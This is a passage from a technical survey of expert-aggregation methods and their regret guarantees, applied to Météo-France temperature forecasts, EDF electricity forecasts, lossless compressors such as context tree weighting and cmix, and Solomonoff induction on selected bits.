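The real temperature should fall below the 10% quantile, or Q10, on only one day in ten, so Q10 used as a temperature forecast is by design too cold on the other nine. Q90 is too warm just as often.

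These experts are much less narrow than a rule for the word "goalkeeper", because each one forecasts every day and most use a full simulation of the atmosphere. But Q10, Q30, Q70 and Q90 are useful mainly on unusual days, which makes them natural specialists. The pool needs them because a weighted average can't be higher or lower than all of its inputs. For almost two weeks in December 2021, every expert except Q10 and Q30 forecast temperatures that were far too high for Chamonix, a town in an Alpine valley, so no weighting of the others could have produced a good forecast.

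Combining experts also lets opposite errors offset each other. Suppose the temperature is 10 °C and two equally weighted experts forecast 8 and 12. Each has a squared error of 4, but their average has none. In general, the squared error of a combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' squared errors minus the weighted variance of their forecasts.

### Why the biased forecasts lose their weight

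The team's preferred algorithm is *Bernstein Online Aggregation* (BOA), a relative of Hedge that calculates a separate learning rate for each expert from the data. BOA uses the gradient trick to compete with fixed mixtures as well as single experts. The trick replaces an expert's squared error with the expert's forecast times the slope of the squared error at the combined forecast.

For example, suppose the combined forecast is 10 °C and the real temperature is 8 °C. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (10 − 8) = 4, so an expert that forecast 7 °C has a substitute loss of 4 × 7 = 28, and one that forecast 12 °C has a loss of 4 × 12 = 48. This favors experts that would have pulled the average in the right direction. Because squared error is convex, the learner's regret on these substitute losses is at least as large as its real regret against any fixed mixture, so a bound on the first also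 bounds the second.

Even so, Pfitzner and colleagues found that the biased quantiles soon had almost no weight, and that Q10 and Q30 stayed near zero throughout the December event. The weights depend on cumulative losses, so good forecasts during a short event can't offset a long record of bad ones. Suppose Q10's squared error is 3 units higher than the best expert's on each of 600 ordinary days, then 25 units lower on each of 12 exceptional days. Its cumulative loss is 1,800 units higher than the best expert's before the event and still 1,500 units higher afterward.

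BOA's guarantee allows this failure because it compares BOA with the best fixed expert or mixture, and a good fixed mixture gives little weight to Q10.

One remedy is to forget old data, and Météo-France has for several years run BOA on a sliding window of the last 60 days. This makes the weights react faster, but shorter windows gave larger average errors in the study, and a 500-day window still missed the December event. Fixed Share also reacted faster but added noise. It suits cases where a new expert becomes the best and stays so for a while, whereas a biased quantile is often the best forecast for only one or a few days.

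### Waking the quantiles with decision trees

*Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* lets the biased quantiles sleep until a learned rule wakes them. The rule uses *gradient-boosted regression trees*, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. The trees predict the error that BOA would make without the four biased quantiles:

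- If they predict a forecast at least 0.5 °C too warm, Q10 and Q30 wake.
- If they predict a forecast at least 0.5 °C too cold, Q70 and Q90 wake.
- Otherwise all four sleep.

The other seven experts are always awake. The trees' inputs resemble what a human forecaster checks in the morning, such as how much the experts disagree and how far each one's forecast was from the day's first observed temperature. Human forecasters couldn't do the job themselves, because Météo-France combines forecasts for more than 2,500 stations and 32 lead times (the number of hours ahead), four times a day. The trees are retrained at every date, separately for each station and lead time.

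BOA treats a sleeping expert's forecast as equal to the combined forecast, so Q10 no longer loses weight on the ordinary days when it sleeps and can have a large weight as soon as it wakes. In the December event, the trees woke the right pair of quantiles and the errors shrank.

### One guarantee that needs good trees and one that does not

The system has two theoretical guarantees, and they differ in how much they depend on the trees. The specialist guarantee carries over to BOA. Its regret against expert i, counting only i's awake rounds, is at most of the order of

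√(sum over i's awake rounds of [slope × (i's forecast − combined forecast)]²).

The guarantee holds however badly the trees choose when to wake Q10. If they woke it on random days, Q10 would do badly on those days and BOA would reduce its weight. But the guarantee would then be of little use, because it would compare BOA with Q10 on days when Q10 was a poor forecast. It also doesn't cover the days when Q10 would have been right but was asleep.

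The team wanted to compete with the best *sequence* of experts, which may switch to a different expert every day. For this they sort the days into nine groups, according to which of the three cases the trees predicted (too warm, too cold or neither) and which one occurred. Their bound is

**regret against the sequence ≤ sum over the nine groups of (days in the group × largest one-day regret in the group).**

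Six of the groups contain the trees' mistakes. If waking the wrong quantiles leads to larger regret than waking the right ones, fewer mistakes mean a smaller bound.

However, perfect trees would only move all the days into the other three groups. Unless the largest one-day regret in those groups is zero, the bound still grows in proportion to the number of days, and the average regret need not shrink. Suppose the trees are perfect and the largest one-day regret is 1 squared degree in each group. Over 1,253 days the bound is 1,253, or 1 per day, which is not very useful when the system's actual squared error averages about 1.5. The rule could make the regret zero by waking only the best expert each day, but then the rule would choose the forecast and BOA would have nothing to combine.

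### What the trees added

The test covered 33 French stations, 18 lead times from 6 to 84 hours, and 1,253 dates between March 2020 and September 2023. The main measure was the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error:

| Forecast | Error (°C) |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the experts | 1.41 |
| Best single expert in hindsight | 1.37 |
| Method of the US National Weather Service | 1.31 |
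| BOA, all experts awake | 1.24 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1.23 |
| BOA with sleeping experts | 1.21 |

On average, BOA with sleeping experts has negative regret here against the best fixed mixture. No theorem guarantees this, but it is possible because the trees can respond to the morning's observations, unlike a fixed mixture.

BOA with sleeping experts was significantly better than the best fixed mixture for 31.3% of the 594 pairs of station and lead time, and significantly worse for 23.1%. Ordinary BOA did much worse. It was never significantly better than the best fixed mixture, and was significantly worse for 78.1% of the pairs.

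The gains were larger in some difficult cases. For early-winter temperatures within a degree of freezing, when forecasters must decide between rain and snow, the error fell from 1.45 to 1.29 °C. For 48-hour forecasts in Chamonix, it fell from 1.68 to 1.54 °C. But at Montpellier, Orange, Perpignan and Tarbes, waking the quantiles tended to make large errors slightly worse.

The trees produced these results with a skill score of only 0.23, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. An earlier version of Part II, from June 2025, used a weaker wake-up rule. It woke the quantiles only for predicted errors of 2.5 °C or more, and its trees had a skill score of 0.11. They detected only about one in seven of the large errors, and the average error stayed at 1.24 °C. Both versions had the same pool, aggregation algorithm and guarantee on awake rounds. The improvement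 came from the wake-up rule, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

With perfect trees, the system's error would fall to 1.08 °C. With the existing trees and specialists that made no errors when awake, it would fall to 0.89 °C. The team concludes that improving the specialists could reduce the error more than improving the trees. But the comparison favors the specialists, because it removes all error on every day when one wakes, and the 0.5 °C threshold makes such days common. In the 2025 version, which woke the specialists less often, the same calculation for perfect specialists gave 1.16 °C, and improving the trees looked like the priority.

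### Electricity, where the calendar does the waking

The French power company EDF had an easier version of the problem. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) combines 24 models of French electricity consumption. Twelve differ from EDF's operational model mainly in how they treat heating, so they sleep in summer. Another eight sleep at times when EDF's researchers know beforehand that these models will do badly, such as the days around public holidays. Nobody has to predict when to wake an expert, so the rule for waking them adds no classification mistakes.

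The French test covered 320 days of half-hourly forecasts, with a median consumption of about 56 gigawatts. The best fixed mixture in hindsight had a root mean squared error of 0.683 gigawatts. Exponential weighting with the gradient trick reached 0.640, and a version of Fixed Share for specialists reached 0.623. In a second test, on 35 models of Slovakian consumption, Fixed Share had an error of 27.8 megawatts, compared with 29.2 for the best fixed mixture.

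Devaine and colleagues report improvements over the best fixed mixture of about 5% for Slovakia and 15% for France. The French figure relies on parameters chosen in hindsight, and it falls to about 9% when the parameters are chosen as the data arrive.

This choice of parameters also weakens the link between the theorems and the results. On the French data, the learning rate that minimizes the proven bound is around one millionth, so low that the algorithm does no better than a plain average of the active experts, with an error of 0.724 gigawatts. The best rates were thousands of times higher. To find them without hindsight, the researchers ran many copies of the algorithm with different rates and followed whichever had the best record so far. They offer no guarantee for this procedure, so the theorems don't explain the good results, which were observed on two datasets.

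The Slovakian data also show how abstaining can make an expert's error look better. The best single expert had an error of 30.4 megawatts, while the best sequence with up to ten switches had 32.1, even though the sequence can choose among all the experts. The sequence did worse because it also has to make a forecast on days when every active expert does badly, and some good experts abstain on those days.

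### A learned combiner as one more expert

Météo-France's trees control which experts BOA may use. A learned model can instead join the pool as an expert, and then the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality. In *AdaWeather*, Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to combine five forecasting systems for temperatures over India. They then gave an online algorithm the network's forecasts along with those of the five systems. If the network fails, the algorithm can shift weight away from it.

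The score for probabilistic forecasts is in degrees, and lower is better. Over 2024 and 2025, the best of the five systems scored 0.583 and the network alone scored 0.541. The online algorithm scored 0.515 without the network and 0.503 with it.

For N experts and temperatures within a range of R degrees, the algorithm's regret against the best fixed mixture is at most

(R(N − 1)/2) × ln T + a constant.

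This grows very slowly with T, but it starts high. With six experts, a range of 50 degrees and 730 days, the first term is about 824, or 1.1 per day. That is more than twice the system's actual loss, so the bound is almost uninformative for a test of this length. The bound also assumes that the algorithm averages over every possible mixture, but the program uses a random sample.

The Météo-France team could protect its system in a similar way by running Hedge with two experts, BOA with sleeping experts and ordinary BOA. The combination would have a regret bound against the better of the two at each station, including the four where waking the quantiles tended to make forecasts worse. The 2025 version of Part II came close to this by using follow-the-leader, which picks whichever of the two has the better record so far for each station and lead time. This policy has no such guarantee in the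 worst case.

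## Data compression: small context models mixed with and without a proof

A lossless compressor shrinks a file so that a matching program can restore it exactly. Many of the strongest compressors are online predictors. They go through the file bit by bit, assign a probability to each bit before reading it, and pass the probabilities to an *arithmetic coder*, which uses few bits for likely outcomes and many for unlikely ones. If the predictor gave the whole file probability P, the output is less than two bits longer than −log₂ P, which is the predictor's total log loss in bits. The predictor's regret is the number of bits that the best member of the comparison class would have saved.

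Two families of compressors combine narrow models that each predict the next bit from a short *context*, such as the last few bits or the current word. Context tree weighting has a tight regret bound. The PAQ and cmix programs produce much smaller files, but researchers have proved much less about them.

### Counting within one context

The narrowest model assumes that every bit is a 1 with the same unknown probability. After a zeros and b ones, the *Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator*, or KT estimator, gives the next bit probability

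(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

of being a 1. It starts at 1/2, moves to 3/4 after a single 1, and to 5/6 after two. (For larger alphabets, every symbol starts with a count of one half, as in *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026).)

The estimator is itself a Bayesian mixture, because its formula comes from averaging over all possible values of the unknown probability. On any string of n bits, its loss exceeds that of the best fixed probability in hindsight by at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, which is about 11 bits for a million-bit string.

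### Averaging over every pruned tree

Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published context tree weighting in 1995. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) restates the method and its bound. Context tree weighting arranges contexts in a tree whose root is the empty context. The root's two children are "the last bit was 0" and "the last bit was 1", and each further level adds one earlier bit, down to a maximum depth D.

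Pruning the tree means stopping at some nodes, which become leaves. Exactly one leaf matches the recent past at any time. A *tree source* is a pruned tree with a fixed probability of a 1 at each leaf. If D is 2, there are five ways to prune: keep only the root, split on the last bit alone, or split again after a 0, after a 1, or after both. Each extra level squares the number of prunings and adds one, so there are 458,330 when D is 5.

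Nobody knows in advance which pruning suits a file, so the method mixes them all. Let KT(c) be the probability that a KT estimator gives to the bits that followed context c. Let 0c and 1c be the two contexts that extend c one bit further into the past. Then

**P(c) = ½ KT(c) + ½ P(0c) × P(1c),**

and at the maximum depth P(c) is just KT(c). The first term stands for stopping at c and the second for splitting. Multiplying two sums produces every pairing of their terms, so P(0c) × P(1c) covers every pruning on one side combined with every pruning on the other. At the root, P is exactly the weighted average over all prunings. A pruning's prior weight is ½ for each decision to stop or split, which favors small trees.

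### A depth-2 example by hand

In the string 11001100, with two zeros placed before it as the first context, each two-bit context occurs twice. The same bit follows it both times: 1 after 00 and 01, and 0 after 11 and 10.

1. At each two-bit context, the KT estimator sees two equal bits and gives them probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
2. After a single 0, the next bits are 1, 0, 1, 0. Their KT probability is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128. The recursion gives ½ × 3/128 + ½ × (3/8)² = 21/256. The node for a single 1 has the same value.
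3. At the root, the KT probability of four zeros and four ones is 35/32,768. The recursion gives ½ × 35/32,768 + ½ × (21/256)² = 511/131,072, or about 0.0039.

The mixture's loss is 8.0 bits, so it has saved nothing on these eight bits. But the weight of the four-leaf tree has risen from 12.5% to 63%, and that of the root-only tree has fallen from 50% to 14%.

Suppose the ninth bit is a 1. Only three nodes match the recent past (the root, "0" and "00"), so only their values change. The root's value becomes 763/262,144. Dividing that by its old value gives 0.75, the probability the mixture assigned to the ninth bit.

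A tree of depth D always requires D + 1 node updates per bit. *Context Tree Switching* reports tests with a depth of 48, where the program updates 49 nodes per bit and the number of prunings has about 50 trillion digits.

### The bound against the best tree source

For every string of n bits and every tree source with L leaves, where L is at most n,

**mixture's loss ≤ tree source's loss + Γ + L × (½ log₂(n/L) + 1),**

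where Γ is the number of stop-or-split decisions in the pruning. Γ is the usual log-loss mixture penalty for the pruning's prior weight, and the last term is the KT penalty, paid once per leaf. If the pattern in the example continued for 100 bits, the best tree source would lose nothing. The bound would be 3 + 13.3 = 16.3 bits, and the mixture's actual loss would be 15.6.

No method can do much better on data that come from a tree source. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (2011) notes that the excess loss per bit approaches a lower limit proved by Jorma Rissanen, which totals about ½ log₂ n bits for each leaf.

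The guarantee is useful only if some tree source predicts the file well, though. A single tree may not suit any part of a file very well, and a small tree often predicts better at first because it has fewer probabilities to learn. Veness and Ng's team therefore replaced the average at each node with a mixture over sequences of choices, so the tree can change partway through the file. This adds at most (d + 1) log₂ n bits to the bound, where d is the depth of the best tree. On the Calgary Corpus, a standard set of test files, the change made some compressed files 7% smaller.

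### Adding evidence instead of averaging it

Matt Mahoney released the first PAQ program in 2002, and Byron Knoll released the similarly designed cmix in 2014. Knoll (2014) describes cmix as a program that predicts each bit by combining many independent models. Some use the last few letters as context, some skip letters, and some search for an earlier copy of the current passage. The models can be very specific; *fx2 cmix*, a variant tuned for Wikipedia text, has one for repeats with a gap of one or two bytes, which mostly helps with escaped characters.

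Since PAQ7, from 2005, these programs have combined their models by *logistic mixing*. The mixer converts each model's probability pᵢ into log odds, adds these up with weights wᵢ, and converts the sum back into a probability p:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = sum over i of wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

Suppose two models each assign probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1, which is odds of 9 to 1. With weights of 1, the combined odds are 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. That is correct if the models use independent clues, and SBayes couldn't produce it. If the models are near copies of each other, the correct probability is 0.9, which weights of ½ produce.

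The mixer learns the weights from the file. After each bit x, it adds

η × (x − p) × ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

to weight i, which is one step of gradient descent on the log loss. With η = 0.02, a 1 raises both weights in the example by 0.0005 and a 0 lowers them by 0.043. If the true odds really are 81 to 1, the many small increases and the rare large decreases cancel, so on average the weights stay at 1.

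*Mixing Strategies in Data Compression* (2013) compares three ways of mixing. A generalized form of logistic mixing did better than both a plain weighted average tuned by gradient steps and a method whose weights are Bayesian posterior probabilities.

### The best single model and the best fixed weighting

The Bayesian bound compares a mixture with its best single member, which can be a weak standard. Suppose model A always gives a 1 probability 0.99, model B always gives it 0.01, and the file alternates between 1 and 0. Each model loses an average of 3.3 bits per bit of the file. A Bayesian mixture that starts with equal weights loses the same, so it has almost no regret against either model. Each 1 raises model A's weight to 0.99 just before a 0 arrives, and the 0 then makes the weights equal again, so the mixture's losses alternate between 1 bit and about 5.7 bits. The best fixed weighting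 is an equal one, which predicts 0.5 every time and loses 1 bit per bit of the file, about 2.3 less than the Bayesian mixture.

Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, give an algorithm that competes with every fixed weighted average of N experts. If expert i gave the outcome probability pᵢ and the mixture gave it M, the expert's new weight is

wᵢ × (1 − η + η pᵢ/M).

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. A smaller η slows the update down, so that the weights don't rush toward whichever expert did well most recently. With a suitable η, the regret over T rounds is at most

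**2√(TN ln N) + ln N nats,**

and the work per round is proportional to N.

For ten experts and a million bits, regret against the best single expert is at most 3.3 bits, while the Soft-Bayes bound against the stronger standard, the best weighting, is about 13,800 bits. With 1,000 experts, the Soft-Bayes bound rises to about 240,000 bits, nearly a quarter of the original file. It falls to about 24,000 bits if only ten of the 1,000 are ever the best expert on any bit and η is tuned for that case.

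Two standard gradient methods are simpler than Soft-Bayes but can do much worse. Orseau and his coauthors show that for any fixed learning rate, the regret of both methods grows almost in proportion to T on some sequences, even with only two experts. This happens when an expert with almost no weight suddenly starts predicting well. The ratio pᵢ/M is then huge, and a single update can move nearly all the weight. Soft-Bayes never raises a weight by more than η in one round.

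Logistic mixing is less vulnerable to this problem because its updates depend on the models' log odds, which stay moderate as long as the program keeps every probability away from 0 and 1. Orseau and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to it.

### What is proved about logistic mixing

PAQ7's mixing had no theoretical justification until 2012. In *Linear and Geometric Mixtures*, Mattern (2013) then proved bounds, for every file and every set of models, on regret relative to the best fixed weights for logistic mixing chosen in hindsight. If the step size η is proportional to 1/√n for a file of n bits, regret grows at most in proportion to √n.

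PAQ normally uses a fixed step size, for which Mattern proves a different bound. The compressed file is at most b times as large as with the best weights, plus a constant. The factor b can be as close to 1 as one likes, but the constant grows as b approaches 1. Suppose a mixer has 100 models whose probabilities never fall below 1/4,096. With b = 1.01, the file is at most 1% larger than with the best weights, plus 64 kilobytes, which is a useful guarantee for a large file. The theorem also allows the comparison weights to change during the file, but adds the constant once for each stretch where they stay fixed.

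However, the 64-kilobyte figure is for weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Such weights can't produce the 81-to-1 prediction, which needs weights that sum to 2. If each weight can be anything from −1 to 1, the constant can be 200 times larger, or about 13 megabytes.

Real PAQ programs also feed the outputs of mixers into other mixers. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) shows that the PAQ networks are special cases of a broader design, the *gated linear network*. Every neuron in such a network is a logistic mixer that predicts the next bit itself, using the predictions of the layer below as its inputs. It has several sets of weights, and the context decides which set it uses. Each neuron learns from its own log loss, without the error signals that ordinary neural networks send backward from the output.

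Every neuron therefore has its own regret bound. For K inputs, C contexts, weights between −1 and 1, and probabilities of at least ε, it is

3K √(Cn) ln(1/ε) nats.

A neuron can copy any one of its inputs by giving it weight 1 and the others 0, so no neuron does much worse than the best neuron in the layer below. Applied layer by layer, this means that the output does not do much worse than the best of the original models. But the bound is weak. With 100 inputs, 256 contexts, ε = 1/4,096 and a file of one gigabyte, it is 644 megabytes for a single neuron.

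The larger gap concerns the network as a whole, because regret is measured separately for each neuron. It compares the neuron's performance with what other weights would have achieved on the inputs the neuron actually received. It doesn't count any improvement that different weights in the lower layers would have made by providing better inputs. The 2017 paper does describe a way to compete with every smaller network obtained by pruning the original.

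It also proves that if the examples are independent draws from a fixed source and the contexts are rich enough, the predictions converge to the true probabilities as the data and the number of layers grow without limit. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its independence assumption does not hold for a Wikipedia dump. *Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019) sketches how a rate might be derived but does not prove one.

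The same 2019 paper shows that these networks are useful beyond compression. One recognized 98% of handwritten digits after a single pass through the training images. The networks also retained old tasks well while learning new ones. An example changes only the weights its context selects, so the others keep their values, as a sleeping specialist's do.

### Results on the same files

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by how well they compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. It also tests them on the first 100 million bytes, called enwik8. The table shows sizes in megabytes as of March 2026, with the older program gzip for comparison. Memory and time are for enwik9.

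| Program | enwik8 | enwik9 | Memory | Compression time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 36.4 | 322.6 | 1.6 MB | 2 minutes |
| CTW 0.1 (context tree weighting) | 23.7 | 212.0 | 144 MB | 5 hours |
| paq8px v206 | 15.8 | 124.7 | 28 GB | 3.4 days |
| cmix v21 | 14.6 | 108.0 | 31 GB | 7.2 days |
| nncp v3.2 | 14.9 | 106.6 | 7.6 GB | 2.8 days |

Context tree weighting has the tighter regret bound, but it produces files about twice as large as those from cmix. The test was not controlled, since cmix had more than 200 times as much memory as CTW 0.1, ran on different hardware, and first prepares the text with a dictionary. The result is still consistent with the theory, because context tree weighting has low regret against tree sources, and even the best tree source may be a mediocre model of English. The mixers in cmix have weaker guarantees, but those guarantees are relative to a much better pool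 of models.

The ranking also counts the decompressor's size, which brings nncp to 107.3 megabytes and cmix to 108.2, so nncp holds the record. According to Bellard's *NNCP*, nncp's latest version uses a Transformer. Version 3 had 199 million parameters, too many to fit in a 0.6-megabyte decompressor, so the network must learn its weights while processing the file. A general network with no hand-built context models does about 1% better than the best collection of such models on the large file and 2% worse on the small one.

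The contrast is imperfect because cmix has included a small recurrent neural network among its models since 2016. The version that introduced the network compressed enwik9 by only 1% more than the previous version.

Descendants of cmix have also done well in the Hutter Prize, which rewards compressing enwik9 within memory and time limits. *fx2 cmix* won in October 2024 with 110.4 megabytes, and *cmix-obias* is a newer submission built on the same code.

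Some newer compressors mix a pretrained language model with simple online predictors. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports 0.723 bits per byte on a document published after the model's training cutoff. nncp reaches 0.853 on enwik9, but the texts differ, and the enwik9 benchmark would count the pretrained model as part of the decompressor.

### Which large classes can be mixed efficiently

Context tree weighting can handle an enormous number of trees because its prior is a product of separate choices, one at each node, so the sum over trees splits into small sums. Fixed Share uses a similar structure in sequences of experts. *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012) uses one for sources that change at unknown times, mixing over many ways of cutting a file into segments. Its regret grows like the number of segments times (log n)².

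Weighted averages of experts are harder. A Bayesian mixture over all possible weightings has regret that grows only like log T, but Orseau and his coauthors know of no way to compute it in time proportional to N. The fastest method they cite with logarithmic regret needs about N² operations per round, which they consider too slow for more than roughly 10,000 experts. They conjecture that no algorithm combines logarithmic regret with linear time while also withstanding experts that suddenly become good.

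Some classes pose a more fundamental obstacle, as rankings of sleeping experts did. Kosoy has pointed out that no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret for some rich classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time limit.

If secure ciphers exist, no efficient learner has low regret against this class. A stream cipher is a short, fast program that turns a secret key of, say, 128 bits into a long string that looks random. For every key, the class contains a program that predicts the string perfectly. A Bayesian mixture over the keys would lose at most 128 bits, however long the string, but computing it directly means trying 2¹²⁸ keys. Any efficient learner that predicted the string much better than chance would break the cipher.

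At the other extreme, Kosoy says that the known efficient algorithms for agents cover only limited classes, such as environments with a small number of states. She expects some class in between to be small enough to be feasible and rich enough to be useful. She thinks the existence of such a class would be the simplest explanation of why deep learning solves so many different problems with fairly simple algorithms, but she can only speculate about what the class looks like.

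## Predicting the even bits: hypotheses that describe only part of a sequence

A learner may have no true hypothesis about a whole sequence but a perfect one about part of it. Suppose that every even-numbered bit in an infinite string is a 1, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that a computer program could reproduce, even probabilistically. Then no computable model of the whole string is true, but a simple rule correctly predicts every even-numbered bit.

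A specialist could express the rule by sleeping on the odd bits. But many Bayesian learners mix complete models, which must assign a probability to every bit, and the Bayesian mixture bound doesn't show whether such a mixture learns the rule. The obvious comparison is with a model that treats the odd bits as coin flips and gives every even bit probability 1 of being a 1. It loses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on each pair of bits, so the mixture loses at most 0.69 nats per pair plus a constant.

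If the odd bits were real coin flips, the mixture would use up that whole allowance on them. But if it can partly predict them and loses only 0.5 nats on each, the bound allows a loss of 0.19 nats on every even bit forever, which is the loss from giving the 1 a probability of only 82%.

### Solomonoff induction

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is the most general mixture of this kind. It uses M(x), the probability that a computer running a program whose bits come from coin flips produces output that begins with the string x. Short programs count most, as in AIXI. Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted average of all computable models, including those that may stop partway through.

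*Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if its forecasts eventually become correct on every computable pattern, as M's do. If the bits are random draws from a computable distribution, M's forecasts also converge to the true probabilities. This result covers the even-bits problem when the odd bits are coin flips, but not when they come from a source that no program can describe.

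The Solomonoff predictor has an unnormalized and a normalized version. The unnormalized version forecasts a 1 after x with probability M(x1)/M(x). Its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, because some programs print x and then halt or run forever without printing anything more, which makes M(x0) + M(x1) less than M(x). The normalized version divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead, so its probabilities add up to 1. The choice of version matters here, although it makes no difference in most theorems about Solomonoff induction.

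Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that normalized Solomonoff induction learns the even bits. Their result covers any program that reads the bits so far and answers 0, 1 or "no prediction", provided that it halts on every possible history and, on the actual sequence, predicts infinitely often and is never wrong. On the rounds when such a program predicts, the probability that normalized Solomonoff induction gives to the correct bit converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

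The proof compares programs that print the history x and later break the rule with programs that print x and keep following the rule. Because the rule is computable, one can edit each program in the first group to halt right after its first violation, so that it prints only a finite string. Programs in the second group can go on printing. Along any infinite sequence, the chance that a random program prints exactly the bits so far and then halts becomes negligible compared with the chance that it prints at least those bits. The programs that break the rule therefore lose nearly all their share of the weight.

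The unnormalized version can fail. Lattimore and colleagues use a similar rule, that each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and construct a sequence that obeys the rule but for which the predicted probability of the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1. They choose the odd bits by tracking successive approximations of M and avoiding whichever continuation has gained weight. At some points, nearly all the remaining weight then belongs to programs that print nothing further, so the predictor repeatedly assigns high probability to the sequence ending instead of to the correct even bit.

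The theorem still holds if the rule halts only on the histories that actually occur, but Lattimore and colleagues suspect that it fails for rules that abstain by never halting. Such a rule could predict the 1s in a list of which programs halt, by running each program and answering 1 if it halts. No computable rule can replace it, because that would solve the halting problem.

### How fast the mixture learns

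The 2011 theorem gives no rate of convergence. For a sequence that a k-bit program generates completely, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns to the wrong bits add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound holds for rules that cover only some of the bits.

*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that it does not. Even when the rule is that every even bit is 0, there are arbitrarily long strings on which the errors on the even bits add up to at least a constant times log N / (log log N)², where N is the length of the string. This bound grows slowly but without limit.

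The squares of the errors do have a finite sum, so the errors must shrink to zero. A new proof of this is useful because the 2011 proof depends on a result that its discoverers had shared only privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. But their bound on the sum of squares grows like k⁴ × 2²ᵏ for a rule with a k-bit program. For a 100-bit rule, the bound is about 10⁶⁸ times an unknown constant. They don't know whether a much smaller bound is possible. By comparison, a specialist with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ adds at most about 69 nats to the learner's loss on the rounds when it is awake.

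### Noisy even bits

Lattimore and colleagues also left open what happens if the rule is probabilistic, for example if each even bit is a 1 with 90% probability. This question remains open for ordinary Solomonoff induction, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers it for a variant.

We can add a hybrid hypothesis to the pool. It predicts a 1 with probability 0.9 on even bits and copies the mixture's own forecast on odd bits. This method, which Chernov and Vovk use for sleeping experts, makes the mixture bound apply to the even bits alone. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can't include the hybrid among its computable models because no program can compute the mixture's forecasts exactly.

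A *reflective oracle* removes this obstacle. It is an idealized device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output a 1, even when that program uses the same device. In borderline cases, where a definite answer could create a contradiction, it answers at random. If every program in the pool can use the device, programs in the pool can compute the mixture's forecasts, so the hybrid belongs to the pool.

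Let d(t) be the gap between the forecast and the rule's probability on round t, counted as zero when the rule is silent. Kusum proves that

**expected sum of d(t)² ≤ ½ (K + C) ln 2,**

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, the forecast is off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 rounds, on average, over the entire future. If the even bits are always 1, the total log loss on them is at most (K + C) ln 2, or 69 nats in this example. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has no such guarantee. However, a computer can only approach a reflective oracle in the limit, without knowing how close it has come, so nobody can run this predictor either.

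### A good regret bound and a foolish policy

Solomonoff induction learns to predict the even bits, although no model in its pool is true of the whole string. A simple example with an agent shows that low regret on a class of environments doesn't guarantee similarly good behavior outside that class.

On every round the agent chooses action X, which costs nothing, or action Y, which costs 1. It then observes a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on the cost. Obviously it should always choose X. Suppose the comparison is with the best policy in each *bandit* environment, meaning an environment where the chances of each observation depend only on the current action. Now consider this policy:

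1. Start with Y.
2. Keep choosing Y as long as the observations so far read 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.
3. After the first departure from that pattern, choose X forever.

If Y produces 0s and 1s like a fair coin, the agent always loses 1 in the first round, loses 1 in the second with probability 1/2, in the third with probability 1/4, and so on. Its expected total loss is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Other probabilities can raise the expected loss slightly, but never above 2.2. The best policy loses nothing, so the agent's expected regret is at most 2.2 in every bandit environment, however long it runs.

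The result looks just as good with discounting, where each round's loss counts γ times as much as the previous round's and the weights add up to 1. Regret in the fair-coin environment is then (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2), which approaches zero as γ approaches 1. This policy learns the class by the usual definition.

In an environment where the observations alternate, starting with 0, the agent chooses Y forever and loses 10,000 units in 10,000 rounds. The regret bound doesn't apply to this environment, which is not a bandit because the next observation depends on the round.

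A little noise in the pattern doesn't necessarily protect the agent. A modified policy could choose Y whenever the observations are roughly balanced between 0s and 1s and rarely repeat, and long runs of this sort are still very unlikely in any bandit environment. A larger class of environments doesn't solve the problem in general either. A class of finite-state environments can include the alternating one, but the policy can then choose Y in response to a different pattern, such as a 1 at every square-free position (one not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and a 0 elsewhere. This sequence is easy to describe, but long stretches of it are very unlikely in every environment in the class.

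Even if no sensible training process would produce such a policy, the regret bound alone doesn't give us a reason to trust the agent. That reason would come from something about the training process.

Stronger requirements exclude the policy. Suppose the agent knows that its actions never affect the observations, and its prior includes at least one environment in which every finite string of observations is possible. A policy that minimizes expected loss under such a prior never chooses Y, because switching to X would lower its loss whatever happened next. The exact optimum is usually too hard to compute, though. Hedge, with "always X" and "always Y" as its experts, also avoids the failure, because its bound holds on every sequence of losses.

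### Hypotheses that leave things out

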